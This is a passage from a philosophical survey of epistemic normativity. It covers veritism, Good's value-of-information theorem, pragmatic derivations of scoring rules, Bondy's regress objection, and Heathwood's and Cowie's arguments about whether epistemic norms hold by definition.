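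Emily's denial is still plainly irrational. Foley's restriction to the present can't explain why, since Emily has all eleven credences now. The case also doesn't depend on the complications of a scientific career, and her evidence about the child in front of her could hardly be better.

An accuracy-first epistemologist can answer that the test should hold the facts fixed. Whatever the other ten children do, the credences that best fit the facts include certainty that there is a child in front of Emily. If all ten come out, someone who believed in all eleven children would score 0, which beats Emily's 1. So her denial fails the same test as the woman's credences about the rain, because another set of credences would be more accurate however things turn out.

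This answer gets the right result, but Emily can't use it to increase her accuracy. If she stopped denying what she sees, the facts would not stay fixed, because each of the ten would then have only an even chance of coming out. Someone who cares about accuracy in the ordinary way, as a doctor cares about her patients' health, would want to know what will happen if she changes her mind, which the fixed-facts test ignores. It may well be the right test for beliefs, but if so, the reason can't be that using it makes people's beliefs as accurate as possible.

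Explanations based on usefulness face similar problems. In *The true, the good and the justified* (2025), Gélineau argues that if epistemic norms came from the usefulness of truth to communities, as Hannon and Woodard suggest, those norms could allow trade-offs between different people's beliefs. For instance, one person might be justified in believing a falsehood because this would help her neighbours learn the truth. He also thinks that such accounts can't give a satisfying answer about what someone alone on a desert island should believe.

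Nevertheless, Gélineau thinks Berker's objection to teleology fails. On his view, a teleologist only needs to say that justified beliefs are ones formed in a way that leads to truth. "Epistemic value" is a placeholder in this explanation and does not name a good that people ought to maximize, so the comparison with utilitarianism is misleading.

This is a good answer to the case of the scientist, since wanting a grant is not a way of finding out whether God exists. It less clearly helps with the man who denies that 7 is prime, because his habit leads to truth nearly every time. The answer also changes what the theory explains. If epistemic value is only a placeholder, the theory may correctly describe which beliefs are justified, but the value of truth can't explain why anyone should care about having justified beliefs.

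### Respecting truth

Some people deny that the right response to something good is to produce more of it. A person who values friendship does not betray one friend to make five new ones. Perhaps someone who values truth likewise respects it in each of her beliefs, even when believing a falsehood would lead her to more true beliefs.

Kurt Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped* (2018), develops a form of veritism that can make use of this idea. He starts from a different puzzle, the swamping problem. Knowledge seems better than a lucky guess, as Meno thought. But if a reliable process is good only because it tends to produce true beliefs, a belief that is already true seems to gain nothing by having come from one, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

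Sylvan faults the assumption that everything of epistemic value other than truth gets its value by leading to truth or by coming from something that does. Appreciating a beautiful painting doesn't create more beauty, but it is good because it is a fitting way to value something good. Sylvan thinks that justified belief is likewise good because it is a fitting way to value accuracy. Valuing accuracy when forming a belief involves being disposed to hold the belief only if one's epistemic reasons make it likely to be accurate.

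He presents this as an account of epistemic value and says that the paper is not an argument against teleological accounts of what people ought to believe, although he rejects those too. But the idea extends easily to Emily and the scientist. Emily would not be valuing accuracy in her belief about the child, nor would the scientist in her belief about God. The idea also fits an example from Sosa, in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*. If Big Brother brainwashed everyone into believing everything in an entirely true encyclopedia, he would have promoted truth, but Sosa denies that this would be entirely good, even epistemically.

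One might object that the scientist does value accuracy. Sylvan understands valuing broadly enough to include seeking something, fostering it and striving to bring it about, and she could be doing all of these when she gives up a belief she holds dear for the sake of a thousand discoveries. The best reply is that her decision to acquire the new belief may express a love of truth, but the belief itself doesn't, because it isn't a response to anything that bears on whether God exists. People can admire her sacrifice and still think her new belief is unjustified.

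That reply seems correct, but it relies on a prior idea of what bears on whether God exists. Sylvan's account of valuing accuracy also refers to epistemic reasons. Respect for truth may therefore explain why it is good to respond to evidence, but not why one thing is evidence for another or how strong that evidence is. A veritist who wants to derive all the rules of good belief from the value of truth must explain those things too.

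### The virtuous inquirer

Duncan Pritchard also thinks that critics have misunderstood what valuing truth involves. His *In Defence of Veritism* (2021) recommends starting with an intellectually virtuous inquirer, someone who is curious, careful and open-minded, and looking at how she values truth. According to Pritchard, she does not try to collect as many truths as she can, and she wants to know and understand things as well as be right about them.

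Some philosophers take this last point to show that truth can't be the only fundamental epistemic good. If it were, they say, inquiry should stop as soon as a person has a true belief, even if she doesn't know that it is true. Pritchard answers with the example of a chef who wants to make delicious food. She tastes her cooking to make sure that it is delicious, not because tasting is a second goal. In the same way, an inquirer seeks knowledge to make sure that she has the truth.

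The virtuous inquirer would presumably not believe in God to get a grant, or deny the existence of a child she can see, but her reason for refusing matters. If she refuses because she loves truth, we need to know why that love doesn't lead her to accept a bargain that would bring her much more truth. If she refuses because a good inquirer believes what the evidence supports, then the description of her character already includes the rules of good belief, so it can't explain them.

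Ylwa Sjölin Wirling (2024) raises a different difficulty in *No Virtuous Insulation*, where she reconstructs an argument for veritism along Pritchard's lines. According to this argument, whatever virtuous inquirers are characteristically committed to for its own sake is a fundamental epistemic good, and they are committed to truth in this way, so truth is a fundamental epistemic good. She argues that someone who uses this method can't also say, as Pritchard does, that epistemic value may not be real value.

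Comparing inquirers with spies shows why. Excellent spies are committed to obtaining secrets, but this shows only what spying aims at, not that secrets are worth having. If an inquirer's commitments are better evidence of what is good, that is because her virtues are admirable in a way that a spy's skills need not be. Pritchard would then have to treat the value of truth as real. That would make his view more interesting, but he could no longer answer the objection about pointless truths by saying that epistemic value may be worth nothing outside epistemology.

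In *Epistemic Rationality and the Value of Truth* (2024), Dandelet argues that these difficulties have a common source. She takes veritism to be the view that a belief is rational because it is a fitting response to the value of truth. A response could be fitting because it promotes truth, obeys a duty to truth, or shows a virtue. She argues that all three versions of veritism face very similar problems, and concludes that we have to look beyond the value of truth to understand epistemic rationality.

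Such problems could easily recur. A biologist might stay convinced of an unpopular theory despite weak evidence because she thinks science gets at the truth faster if somebody defends each serious possibility. Her conviction could promote truth, and she might regard it as a duty or a kind of intellectual courage, but it would still be stronger than her evidence supports. A veritist could say that believing for such reasons is not a *fitting* response to the value of truth, but would then have to explain what makes a response fitting without simply appealing to the evidence.

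### Reasons that do not come from a goal

Charles Côté-Bouchard argued in 2017 that epistemic norms do not get their authority from value of any kind. If they did, following them would always have to be good in some relevant sense. He thinks it is not when the subject is completely trivial, as it is for the passer-by who reads the register at the Hume memorial. Even a veritist who could explain Emily's case would therefore have to explain what is good about the passer-by's belief.

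Kiesewetter (2024), in *Epistemic Normativity Without Epistemic Teleology*, presents the difficulty as three claims that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. Epistemic reasons are normative, so they really do count in favour of a belief.
2. Reasons are normative only if it is good to conform to them.
3. It need not be good to conform to epistemic reasons.

Maguire and Woods could accept all three claims if "normative" had their weaker sense, in which the rules of chess are normative too. If it means having real authority, they would reject the first. Kiesewetter rejects the third. He also rejects the teleological explanation of why conforming to epistemic reasons is good, and suggests two others that he thinks avoid its problems. It may be good because it accords with the virtue of being responsive to reasons, or because it is good to conform to normative reasons as such, whatever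 they are reasons for.

On either suggestion, the passer-by does something good in believing what the register shows, even if the number of visitors is worth nothing to anyone. Emily's denial has no such merit, because the children in the summerhouse give her no epistemic reason to think there is nobody in front of her. Kiesewetter can say this without a rule for balancing one belief against another.

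The drawback of Kiesewetter's account is that value no longer explains the reasons. If it is good to believe what the register shows because there is a normative reason to believe it, then the reason can't exist because believing it is good. The account is consistent, but it gives little help to someone who doubts that the passer-by has a reason at all. A chess enthusiast could make the same claim about chess reasons, so Kiesewetter needs independent grounds for thinking epistemic reasons are different.

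### Norms with two sources

Gélineau defends teleology against Berker but doesn't think the value of truth explains every epistemic norm. He distinguishes substantive norms, which the value of truth explains, from basal norms, which come from the good functioning of the mechanisms by which people form and revise beliefs. He thinks this division is possible on any plausible account of why truth is valuable.

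When a doctor is about to prescribe penicillin, the importance of being right could explain why she ought to check carefully whether her patient is allergic to it. But if she then reads that he is allergic and goes on believing that he isn't, something has gone wrong with the way she forms beliefs. The same would be true if she misread a register of visitors to the Hume memorial, even though being right about who visited has no importance.

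This division handles many of the cases well. Emily can recognise the value of having accurate beliefs about ten more children, but a person whose mind was working properly would still believe in the child she sees. The passer-by's mind should work the same way, so we can criticise her for ignoring the register without finding any value in the total. We also no longer need to show that following the evidence always produces the most truth.

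Whether a belief breaks a basal norm depends on what it is for the mechanism that produced it to function well. If a mechanism's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for, one that makes people overrate themselves may be functioning perfectly, as McKay and Dennett think sometimes happens. The flattering beliefs it produces would then break no basal norm. If its function is to produce true beliefs or to follow the evidence, these beliefs do break one, but we need a reason to describe the function that way rather than in terms of survival.

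It is also not obvious that a person has a reason to function well when they would do better otherwise. If the hypnotist kept Max from believing his colleague until after the episode, Max's mind would not be working properly that evening, but that alone does not seem to give him a reason to refuse the offer.

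## Whether the value of truth can be derived from other ends

Max might have a reason to refuse the hypnotist's offer if he were going to need the truth about the ending for something else. Instrumentalists think every reason to want the truth is of this kind, and Kornblith argued informally that anyone with desires has such reasons. Decision theorists have made the argument precise by calculating how much an agent who cares about outcomes, and not at all about truth, gains by learning more before she acts.

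### Free information

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should collect new evidence, given that the probability of a claim on one's existing evidence is already correct relative to that evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in a 1967 paper that new evidence leads to better choices. Others had proved the central result before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to Hosiasson's neglected 1931 paper. Frank Ramsey also proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he left unpublished when he died in 1930.

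The agent in Good's theorem maximises expected utility. She gives each possible outcome a number for how much she values it, weights these numbers by her credences, and picks the option with the highest total. When she learns something, she updates by conditionalization, which many philosophers call Bayes' rule. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of her coming choice, and raises it if she thinks the information might lead her to rank another option above the one she would otherwise have picked.

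Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if a claim H is true and costs her 10 if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.5, so the bet is worth 0 to her, the same as refusing it. But she can first take a free test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not H is true.

- If the test is positive, her credence rises to 0.8. The bet is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so she accepts it.
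- If the test is negative, her credence falls to 0.2. The bet is now worth −6, so she refuses it and gets 0.

She thinks the two results are equally likely, so choosing after the test is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. She should be willing to pay up to 3 for the test, although her only interest in H is the bet.

The proof is short. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ) be the expected utility of option *a* given *E*ₖ. If she chooses now, she has to pick one option for all the cases, so the best she can expect is

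the maximum, over options *a*, of Σ *P*(*E*ₖ) × *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ).

If she looks first, she can pick the best option for each case separately, and expects

Σ *P*(*E*ₖ) × (the maximum, over options *a*, of *U*(*a* | *E*ₖ)).

The second amount can't be smaller than the first, because she could pick the same option in every case and do as well as before. In the example, accepting the bet whatever the test shows is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0, and refusing it after a negative result raises this to 3.

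Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that true information can lead to a worse choice. Suppose staying indoors is worth 8 to someone whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. If he thinks all three equally likely, going out has an expected value of 7, so he stays in. If he then learns that it is either sunny or windy, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so he goes. If it is in fact windy, he gets 6 instead of 8. But the theorem is about what he can expect before he finds out whether it is raining. He can expect 9⅓ if he finds out before choosing, compared with 8 if he doesn't, because he gains more when it is sunny than he loses when it is windy.

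Information that can't change a choice is worth nothing on this account. If the woman's credence in H had been 0.9, the bet would have been worth 8 to her. A negative test would have lowered her credence only to about 0.69, so she would have accepted the bet anyway. She would still have expected the test to make her credence more accurate, but Good's theorem gives her no reason to care about that.

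The theorem also assumes Bayes' rule, which an instrumentalist would want to derive. Michael Nielsen has filled part of this gap. According to Pettigrew, Nielsen proved that only agents who update by Bayes' rule, and who evaluate their options in a certain way, are guaranteed that free information will not have negative expected value, whatever decision they face. So anyone who wants Good's guarantee has to follow the rule.

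### When information does not help

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions of his proof. One is that the information is free, but most information costs something. This is easily handled by subtracting the cost, so the woman should take her test if it costs less than 3. The cost can also be time she could have spent on something else, such as making a sandwich (Pettigrew's example). For most truths about grains of sand, the effort of reading the answer would outweigh the expected benefit.

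The proof also assumes that looking does not affect anything on which the success of her options depends. This assumption can fail when other people react to what she knows. If a hostage sees his kidnapper's face, he learns something for free, but the kidnapper now has a strong reason not to release him. Similarly, an insurer may cover a woman against a disease only if she has not been tested for it.

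Attitudes to risk cause a different problem, because many people don't maximise expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais described someone who holds one of 100 lottery tickets and faces two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
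| D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Allais claimed that many people prefer A to B because A is certain, but prefer D to C because neither is certain and D offers more. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. But many philosophers hesitate to call it irrational, and some theories of choice, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, allow it.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, before she chooses, whether her ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, A and C both give her a certain million, while B and D both give her ten chances in eleven of five million. If she would then take the gamble, finding out amounts to exchanging A for B in the first choice. If she would take the certain million, it amounts to exchanging D for C in the second. She prefers A to B and D to C, so in one of the two choices she would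 pay not to know. A defender of Good can reply that her preferences are irrational, but the derivation then depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and not just on the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends.

Even true and free evidence can do harm if a person misreads it. Pettigrew imagines having a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, which are equally likely as far as anyone else knows. When someone asks its colour, he says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. She can then take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before she asks, the gamble is worth −⅓, so she would refuse it. But if she takes his answer at face value, she thinks the probability of teal is ½ whichever answer he gives, and the gamble seems to be worth ½. She therefore always accepts and loses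 ⅓ on average, although he never says anything false.

Her mistake is to consider only what he said, not why he said it. If she knew his policy, she would realise that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and would refuse the gamble when she heard it. She would then gain ⅓ on average. So how much evidence is worth to someone depends on how well she understands where it came from. But evidence can be valuable without making her certain of anything. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people whose evidence is uncertain.

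### Usefulness averaged over many decisions

People often don't know what decisions they will face. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds in this case, provided that the agent also takes into account what she learns from the decision she faces. For example, if a stranger at a racecourse offers surprisingly good odds on a horse, his offer is evidence about the horse. Uncertainty about future decisions also gives instrumentalists a way to derive the value of accuracy.

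In a single decision, a person's choice depends only on whether their credence is above or below some threshold. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth −1 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it is worth −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Taking it has the higher expected value if her credence in rain is above 0.4. For this decision, a credence of 0.41 is as useful to her as one of 0.99.

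Getting wet is 3 units worse for her than carrying the umbrella in the rain, and carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it at home. Rescaled to add up to 1, these losses are 0.6 and 0.4. In general, if the threshold for acting is *t*, the rescaled loss is 1 − *t* for wrongly refusing to act and *t* for wrongly acting.

Now suppose that Alice will base some decision on her credence in a claim, but has no idea what the threshold will be, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the claim is true and her credence is *c*, she makes a mistake only when the threshold is *c* or higher. Adding up the losses over those thresholds gives her average loss:

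∫ from *c* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *c*)²/2.

If the claim is false, she makes a mistake only when the threshold is below *c*, and her average loss is

∫ from 0 to *c* of *t* d*t* = *c*²/2.

In both cases the loss is half the Brier score, which is the squared distance between her credence and the truth. For example, raising her credence in a truth from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers her average loss from 0.045 to 0.005. She benefits only if the threshold is between 0.7 and 0.9, but she doesn't know in advance whether it will be. So although Alice cares only about making good choices, she should evaluate her credences exactly as someone who valued accuracy itself and measured it by the Brier score would.

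This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). His method for comparing forecasters covers both scoring rules and simple choices between two options. Levinstein uses the theorem to let some thresholds matter more than others, multiplying the loss at each threshold *t* by a weight *m*(*t*) before adding up the losses. The weight is how likely a person thinks she is to face a decision with a threshold near *t*, multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake. If *m*(*t*) is positive at almost every threshold, the result is a strictly proper measure of accuracy, and apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every such measure comes from some choice of *m*(*t*).

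This lets instrumentalists explain why a good measure of accuracy has to be strictly proper, a question that troubles accuracy-first epistemologists. Alice expects to choose best if she relies on her own credences, so she expects no others to be more useful to her. Levinstein assumes that practically rational people obey the laws of probability, however, rather than deriving those laws in this way. His reason is that someone could sell people who break these laws a set of bets that is certain to lose.

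The choice of scoring rule then depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Giving every threshold the same weight produces the Brier score. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 can produce the logarithmic score, which penalises a credence of *c* in a truth by −ln *c*, a penalty that grows without limit as *c* approaches 0. The logarithmic score is roughly right for someone who wonders whether her house will burn down, because she will pay much more for insurance at a credence of 0.01 than at 0.0001. But Levinstein points out that the difference between one in a million and one in ten million will hardly ever affect what she does. For credences about rain, the thresholds that matter are mostly in the middle.

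Different measures can also rank evidence differently. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team has won. She can find out who was pitching, which will change her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20 per cent chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. The first option has the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but the second has a slightly better expected logarithmic score (about 0.55 against 0.56). So there may be no answer to which option would bring her closer to the truth unless we choose a measure. Some comparisons come out the same on every strictly proper measure. For instance, a poll of 5,000 voters is better than an equally well-run poll of 50.

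If *m*(*t*) is the same at every threshold, someone who wants accuracy only for unknown future decisions will rank credences the same way as someone who values it for its own sake and uses the Brier score. Their rankings differ once the decision is known. If Alice learns that her credence in rain will only ever affect whether she takes an umbrella, she gains nothing by raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, even if it is going to rain, whereas someone who valued accuracy for its own sake would still gain.

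Similarly, Levinstein gives very little weight to whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because we are very unlikely to bet on it. On this view, accuracy about a claim is worth nothing to someone who is certain that none of her decisions will depend on it. This fits most people's reactions to the sand, but it also implies that accuracy about the register at the Hume memorial is worth nothing to the passer-by who reads it.

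Levinstein also sets aside the cases in which false beliefs seem most useful. For simplicity, he assumes that a person's credence in a claim does not affect whether it is true, and that she gets no direct benefit from having a belief, such as the pleasure of thinking her colleagues are fond of her. The jump over the ravine violates the first assumption, because confidence affects whether the jump succeeds, and many flattering beliefs violate the second. The derivation therefore gives people a much better reason to be accurate about the weather than about their own talents.

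### The regress objection

Good and Levinstein both take the agent's credences as given. When the woman calculates that her test is worth 3, she relies on her own opinion that it is right 80 per cent of the time. If it is really wrong 80 per cent of the time, she will accept the bet when it is worth −6 and refuse it when it is worth 6, and the test will leave her 3 worse off on average. Someone who thinks that her horoscope is right 80 per cent of the time can conclude by the same calculation that reading it is worth 3. She may have no good grounds for trusting it, but that is an epistemic criticism that Good's theorem does not supply.

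Harvey Siegel objected to instrumentalism on the basis of this need for good grounds, and Bondy (2012), in *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, develops his objection into a regress. Bondy imagines Jim, who wants a pizza and can afford only one phone call. A week ago his favourite pizzeria put up a sign saying that it would close for two weeks, and he has just seen that another one is open. The favourite has in fact reopened early, but Jim has no way of knowing this. Calling it would get him a pizza, but it would be irrational. So it is not enough that a means will work. The argument then goes roughly like this:

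1. Taking a means to an end is rational only if the evidence makes it rational to believe that the means will serve the end.
2. If all rationality is instrumental, this belief is itself rational only as a means to some end, such as having true beliefs.
3. So, by step 1, the evidence must make it rational to believe that holding the first belief will serve that end.
4. This further belief needs another to support it in the same way, and so on without end.

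Some philosophers, such as Peter Klein, think that an endless chain of reasons can be harmless. Bondy replies that the beliefs in this chain soon become too complicated for anyone to hold. He adds that the objection does not depend on the regress, because defining epistemic rationality in terms of instrumental rationality is circular if instrumental rationality already requires epistemically rational beliefs.

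An instrumentalist might do better to deny that step 1 applies to beliefs. Jim chooses a phone call as a means, so it matters whether he has grounds for thinking it will work. But when McGrath turns and sees his cat on the bookshelf, he does not choose his belief as a means to anything. Perhaps his belief is rational just because the way he formed it does in fact serve his ends. Bondy answers a similar reply by noting that step 1 does not require people to be aware of what their evidence supports, so dropping the demand for awareness does not stop the regress. Bondy is right, but an instrumentalist could also drop the demand for evidential support. She would then face something like Berker's problem for reliabilists, since a habit of judging each number not to be prime might serve someone's ends very well and still produce unjustified beliefs.

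Another reply is that instrumentalists can try to explain why epistemic norms have authority without explaining what makes a belief epistemically rational. Bondy agrees that the value of epistemic rationality is a separate question. Explaining the authority of the norms while relying on them need not be circular. A biologist uses her eyes when she studies why eyes are useful, and this does not weaken her explanation. Likewise, following the evidence could help people achieve their ends even if nobody had any grounds for believing that it did. Neither this explanation nor any other argument would persuade someone who ignored evidence altogether.

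This reply works only if a person can have a reason without having grounds for thinking that she has it. That is plausible, since Jim had a reason to call his favourite pizzeria, although he could not have known it. But if reasons depend on what will in fact work, it is hard to see why Jim has any reason to follow his evidence about that pizzeria, since following it means missing the pizza he likes best. Instrumentalists can say that he should do what has the highest *expected* utility, but they then have to say which probabilities to use. If they use a person's own credences, the woman who trusts her horoscope has a reason to read it. If they use the credences that the evidence supports, she has no such reason, but their explanation then relies on facts about evidential support that they do not derive from anyone's ends. If they appeal to the general usefulness of following the evidence,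 they again face McGrath's objection that a good policy gives only a weak reason in a particular case.

Bondy later combined the two approaches. According to the introduction to a Syndicate symposium on his 2018 book, he holds that evidence determines which beliefs are epistemically rational, whatever anyone's goals, but that whether a person ought to have those beliefs depends on whether she has a reason to get at the truth about the matter. Someone who accepts this derives only the reason to care about good evidence from people's ends, not the standard for what counts as good evidence. The passer-by's belief about the Hume memorial is then epistemically rational because the register supports it, but if she has no reason to get the number right, it is not a belief she ought to have.

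## Whether "believe what is true" holds by definition

Bondy thinks that the evidence determines which beliefs are rational, whatever anyone's goals. If so, something should explain why evidence is the right standard, though many people would say that no explanation is necessary. To them, asking why one should believe what is true, or what the evidence supports, is like asking why bachelors are unmarried. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, so that anyone who sincerely denies it has misunderstood one of them. A sentence can be certain without being analytic. For example, it is certain that the sun is bigger than the moon, but someone who denies this may understand every word and simply not know the astronomy.

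### Three sentences

"Believe what is true" is an instruction, so it can't itself be true by definition. At least three sentences might underlie it, and some are closer to being analytic than others.

The safest candidate is "A belief is correct if and only if it is true". Suppose a traveller agrees that the left fork leads to Larissa, and that her guide believes it does, but denies that his belief is correct. She may mean that he was guessing, or that his belief will get them into trouble. If she means nothing like that, it is hard to see what she thinks "correct" means. But the sentence seems analytic only because "correct" adds so little to "true". When constitutivists restate it as a norm about what people ought to believe, it becomes open to dispute. Carr denies that people ought to believe all and only truths, and even if she is wrong, it is not because she misunderstands the word "belief".

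The second sentence is "One should believe what the evidence supports". The person at the ravine can deny this without misusing any words, because she may think that, all things considered, she should believe she can make the jump. The sentence could hold by definition only if "should" is epistemic. Even then it is too demanding, for the same reason that an obligation to believe every truth is. "It is epistemically reasonable to believe what the evidence makes likely" is a better candidate for a definitional truth, and anyone who denies it seems confused.

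"A rational agent values truth" is much less like a definition. The agent in Good's theorem cares about her winnings and not about truth, and decision theorists don't contradict themselves when they call her rational. Defining "rational" to require valuing truth would not show that a consistent and well-informed agent must value it. The sentence may seem analytic because people confuse it with the previous one. Following the evidence is part of what most people mean by being rational, but an accountant can do that without wanting the truth for its own sake.

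### Moore's open question

In 1903 G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good". If "good" simply meant "pleasant", the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Since it isn't silly, Moore concluded that the two words differ in meaning. He thought that any other attempt to define "good" in terms of natural properties, such as those psychologists study, would fail in the same way.

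Chris Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, makes the test more precise. A question is open if someone could answer it either way without showing that she lacks a concept, means something unusual by a word, or is incoherent. He imagines a hedonist, a philosopher convinced that pleasure, and only pleasure, is good in itself. A colleague who has considered the same arguments thinks malicious pleasure is not good at all. The hedonist has to conclude that his colleague is wrong, but he need not conclude that his colleague misunderstands "good".

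Heathwood argues that a definition can pass Moore's test without being obvious. In his example, someone concludes that a bachelor is simply an unmarried man, and then meets a woman who denies that the Pope is a bachelor. She insists that she isn't just thinking of his eligibility for marriage. If this definition is right, Heathwood says, she doesn't grasp what a bachelor is, even though the definition took some thought to find.

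This example is less clear than he needs, since many fluent speakers hesitate about the Pope. The test relies on judging whether two people disagree about the facts or only about a word, which can be hard. Perhaps this is why philosophers have drawn such different conclusions from it. According to *Moore's Open Question Maneuvering*, non-naturalists used it to defend non-natural moral properties, non-cognitivists used it to support their own theories of moral language, and more recent critics have ridiculed it.

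The test also applies only to claims that are supposed to hold by definition. Whether water is H₂O was once an open question, even though water was H₂O all along. Someone could argue that goodness likewise turns out to be pleasure. Heathwood rejects this too, but on the separate ground that moral words don't work the way such a discovery would require.

### Sally and the wet streets

Heathwood then applies the test to epistemology. Sally sees in the morning that the streets are wet. She agrees that, given this and everything else she knows, it very probably rained. But she denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe it did. To Heathwood, she seems not to understand what she is saying, like someone who says that a man is an uncle only if his sibling has a son.

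Pascal thought the evidence left God's existence undecided, but that belief in God was still reasonable. Heathwood replies that this makes sense only because "reasonable" here means something like "in our interest". If we say "epistemically reasonable" instead, the claim no longer seems coherent.

Heathwood concludes that to call a belief reasonable for Sally is just to say that her evidence makes it likely. Philosophers call this a reduction, because it expresses an apparently normative fact in non-normative words. He thinks we can reduce epistemic facts this way but not moral ones. As a moral realist, he regrets that epistemic facts can be reduced, because he would have liked to cite them as another example of irreducible normative facts.

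The exact analysis is disputed. Richard Rowland considers a version on which a reason to believe something is any fact that makes it more probable. Heathwood's being in his office makes it more probable that he will die there today, but Rowland denies that this is a reason to believe he will. Heathwood answers that it is a very weak reason, because the belief would be even more irrational if he weren't in his office.

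Heathwood also thinks that counterexamples don't matter much. Suppose some analysis in terms of probability fits every case. We can then ask whether someone who accepts the probability but denies that the belief is reasonable is confused or merely wrong. Heathwood thinks such a person is always confused.

Lotteries make this harder to accept. A woman who holds one of a million tickets can be almost certain that it has lost, but some philosophers think she shouldn't simply believe that it has lost until she hears the result. They may be mistaken, but they don't sound confused the way Sally does. Heathwood can reply in terms of degrees of belief, since "My evidence makes it 99.9999 per cent likely that I lost, but is it reasonable to be that confident?" does sound like a closed question. So his argument works better for credences than for beliefs that a person either has or lacks.

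### Cowie's dilemma

Christopher Cowie turns the possibility of a reduction into a dilemma. Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, directs it at an argument for moral facts, but it also bears on whether evidence gives anyone a categorical reason:

1. Epistemic reasons either are relations of evidential support, meaning that one thing makes another more probable, or they are something more.
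2. If they are relations of support, we can reduce them to facts about probability. They may then be categorical without being mysterious, but they are no longer a good model for irreducible moral reasons.
3. If they are something more, a person who doubts that there are categorical reasons can accept all the facts about evidence and deny that these reasons exist.

To illustrate the third step, Cowie imagines seeing a departure board that lists a train at 08.25. The board seems to give him a reason to believe that the train leaves then, whether or not he wants to believe it. A moral error theorist will agree that the board makes an 08.25 departure likely. But she already denies that there is a categorical reason not to torture the innocent, so she is unlikely to mind denying that there is a categorical reason to believe something about a train.

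Cowie thinks that evidential support is not a reason with real authority. He compares epistemic reasons to those of games, etiquette and law. An unjust law may give someone a legal reason to do something terrible, but not a real reason to do it. The same could be true of evidence about a matter that interests nobody. It supports the truth of a claim, but Cowie sees no good argument that it also counts in favour of believing the claim. He admits that this won't persuade philosophers who disagree, so he argues that their view fails to support moral realism either way.

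Cuneo and Case, reviewing Cowie's later book *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, suggest what the "something more" might be. They agree that strong evidence for a trivial truth typically gives nobody a genuine reason to believe it. They think such reasons depend on whether a belief would contribute to states like understanding and wisdom. They mention the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose machines look after them so well that they no longer need to be rational to get what they want. Cuneo and Case think these people would still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition.

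This view is substantive, not true by definition. The question "This would add to their understanding, but is it worth believing?" is as open as Moore's question about pleasure. Philosophers who choose this side of the dilemma have to argue, as Ross did, that understanding is worth having, rather than rely on the meanings of words.

### Definitions and authority

Suppose that Heathwood is right and that "epistemically reasonable" means "likely given your evidence". Then the reader of the register at the Hume memorial could form a belief that is reasonable by definition. But bishops in chess also move diagonally by definition, and this gives nobody a reason to move one. She could accept the definition and still ask whether she should have the belief.

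*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a "new open question" of this sort for any kind of ought, moral as well as epistemic. So the passer-by's question shows a limit to what definitions can establish, rather than a weakness specific to epistemic standards.

A defender of Heathwood could object that reducing something doesn't make it less important. Water did not become less useful when chemists found out what it was. Likewise, if reasonable beliefs have authority, and being reasonable is being likely on one's evidence, then so do beliefs that are likely on one's evidence. This argument is valid, but its premise that reasonable beliefs have authority doesn't follow from the definition.

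Heathwood's own test suggests that authority isn't part of the meaning of "reasonable". Maguire and Woods think that evidence determines which beliefs are correct but not what anyone just plain ought to believe. If authority were part of the meaning, they would be as confused as Sally. But one can disagree with them without suspecting that they misunderstand the question, so they seem more like the colleague who doubts that malicious pleasure is good.

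In *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, Campbell (2017) argues instead that nobody can coherently deny that there are irreducible, categorical epistemic reasons. He compares the claim that epistemic norms are not categorical to "It is raining, but I don't believe it". That sentence is absurd to assert, but it can be true. Even if denying categorical reasons were absurd in the same way, it would not follow that they exist by definition.

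### Green and grue

Heathwood and Cowie both need evidential support to be non-normative. If "likely given my evidence" already meant something like "reasonable to expect given my evidence", Sally would contradict herself, but the equivalence would not reduce a normative claim to a non-normative one.

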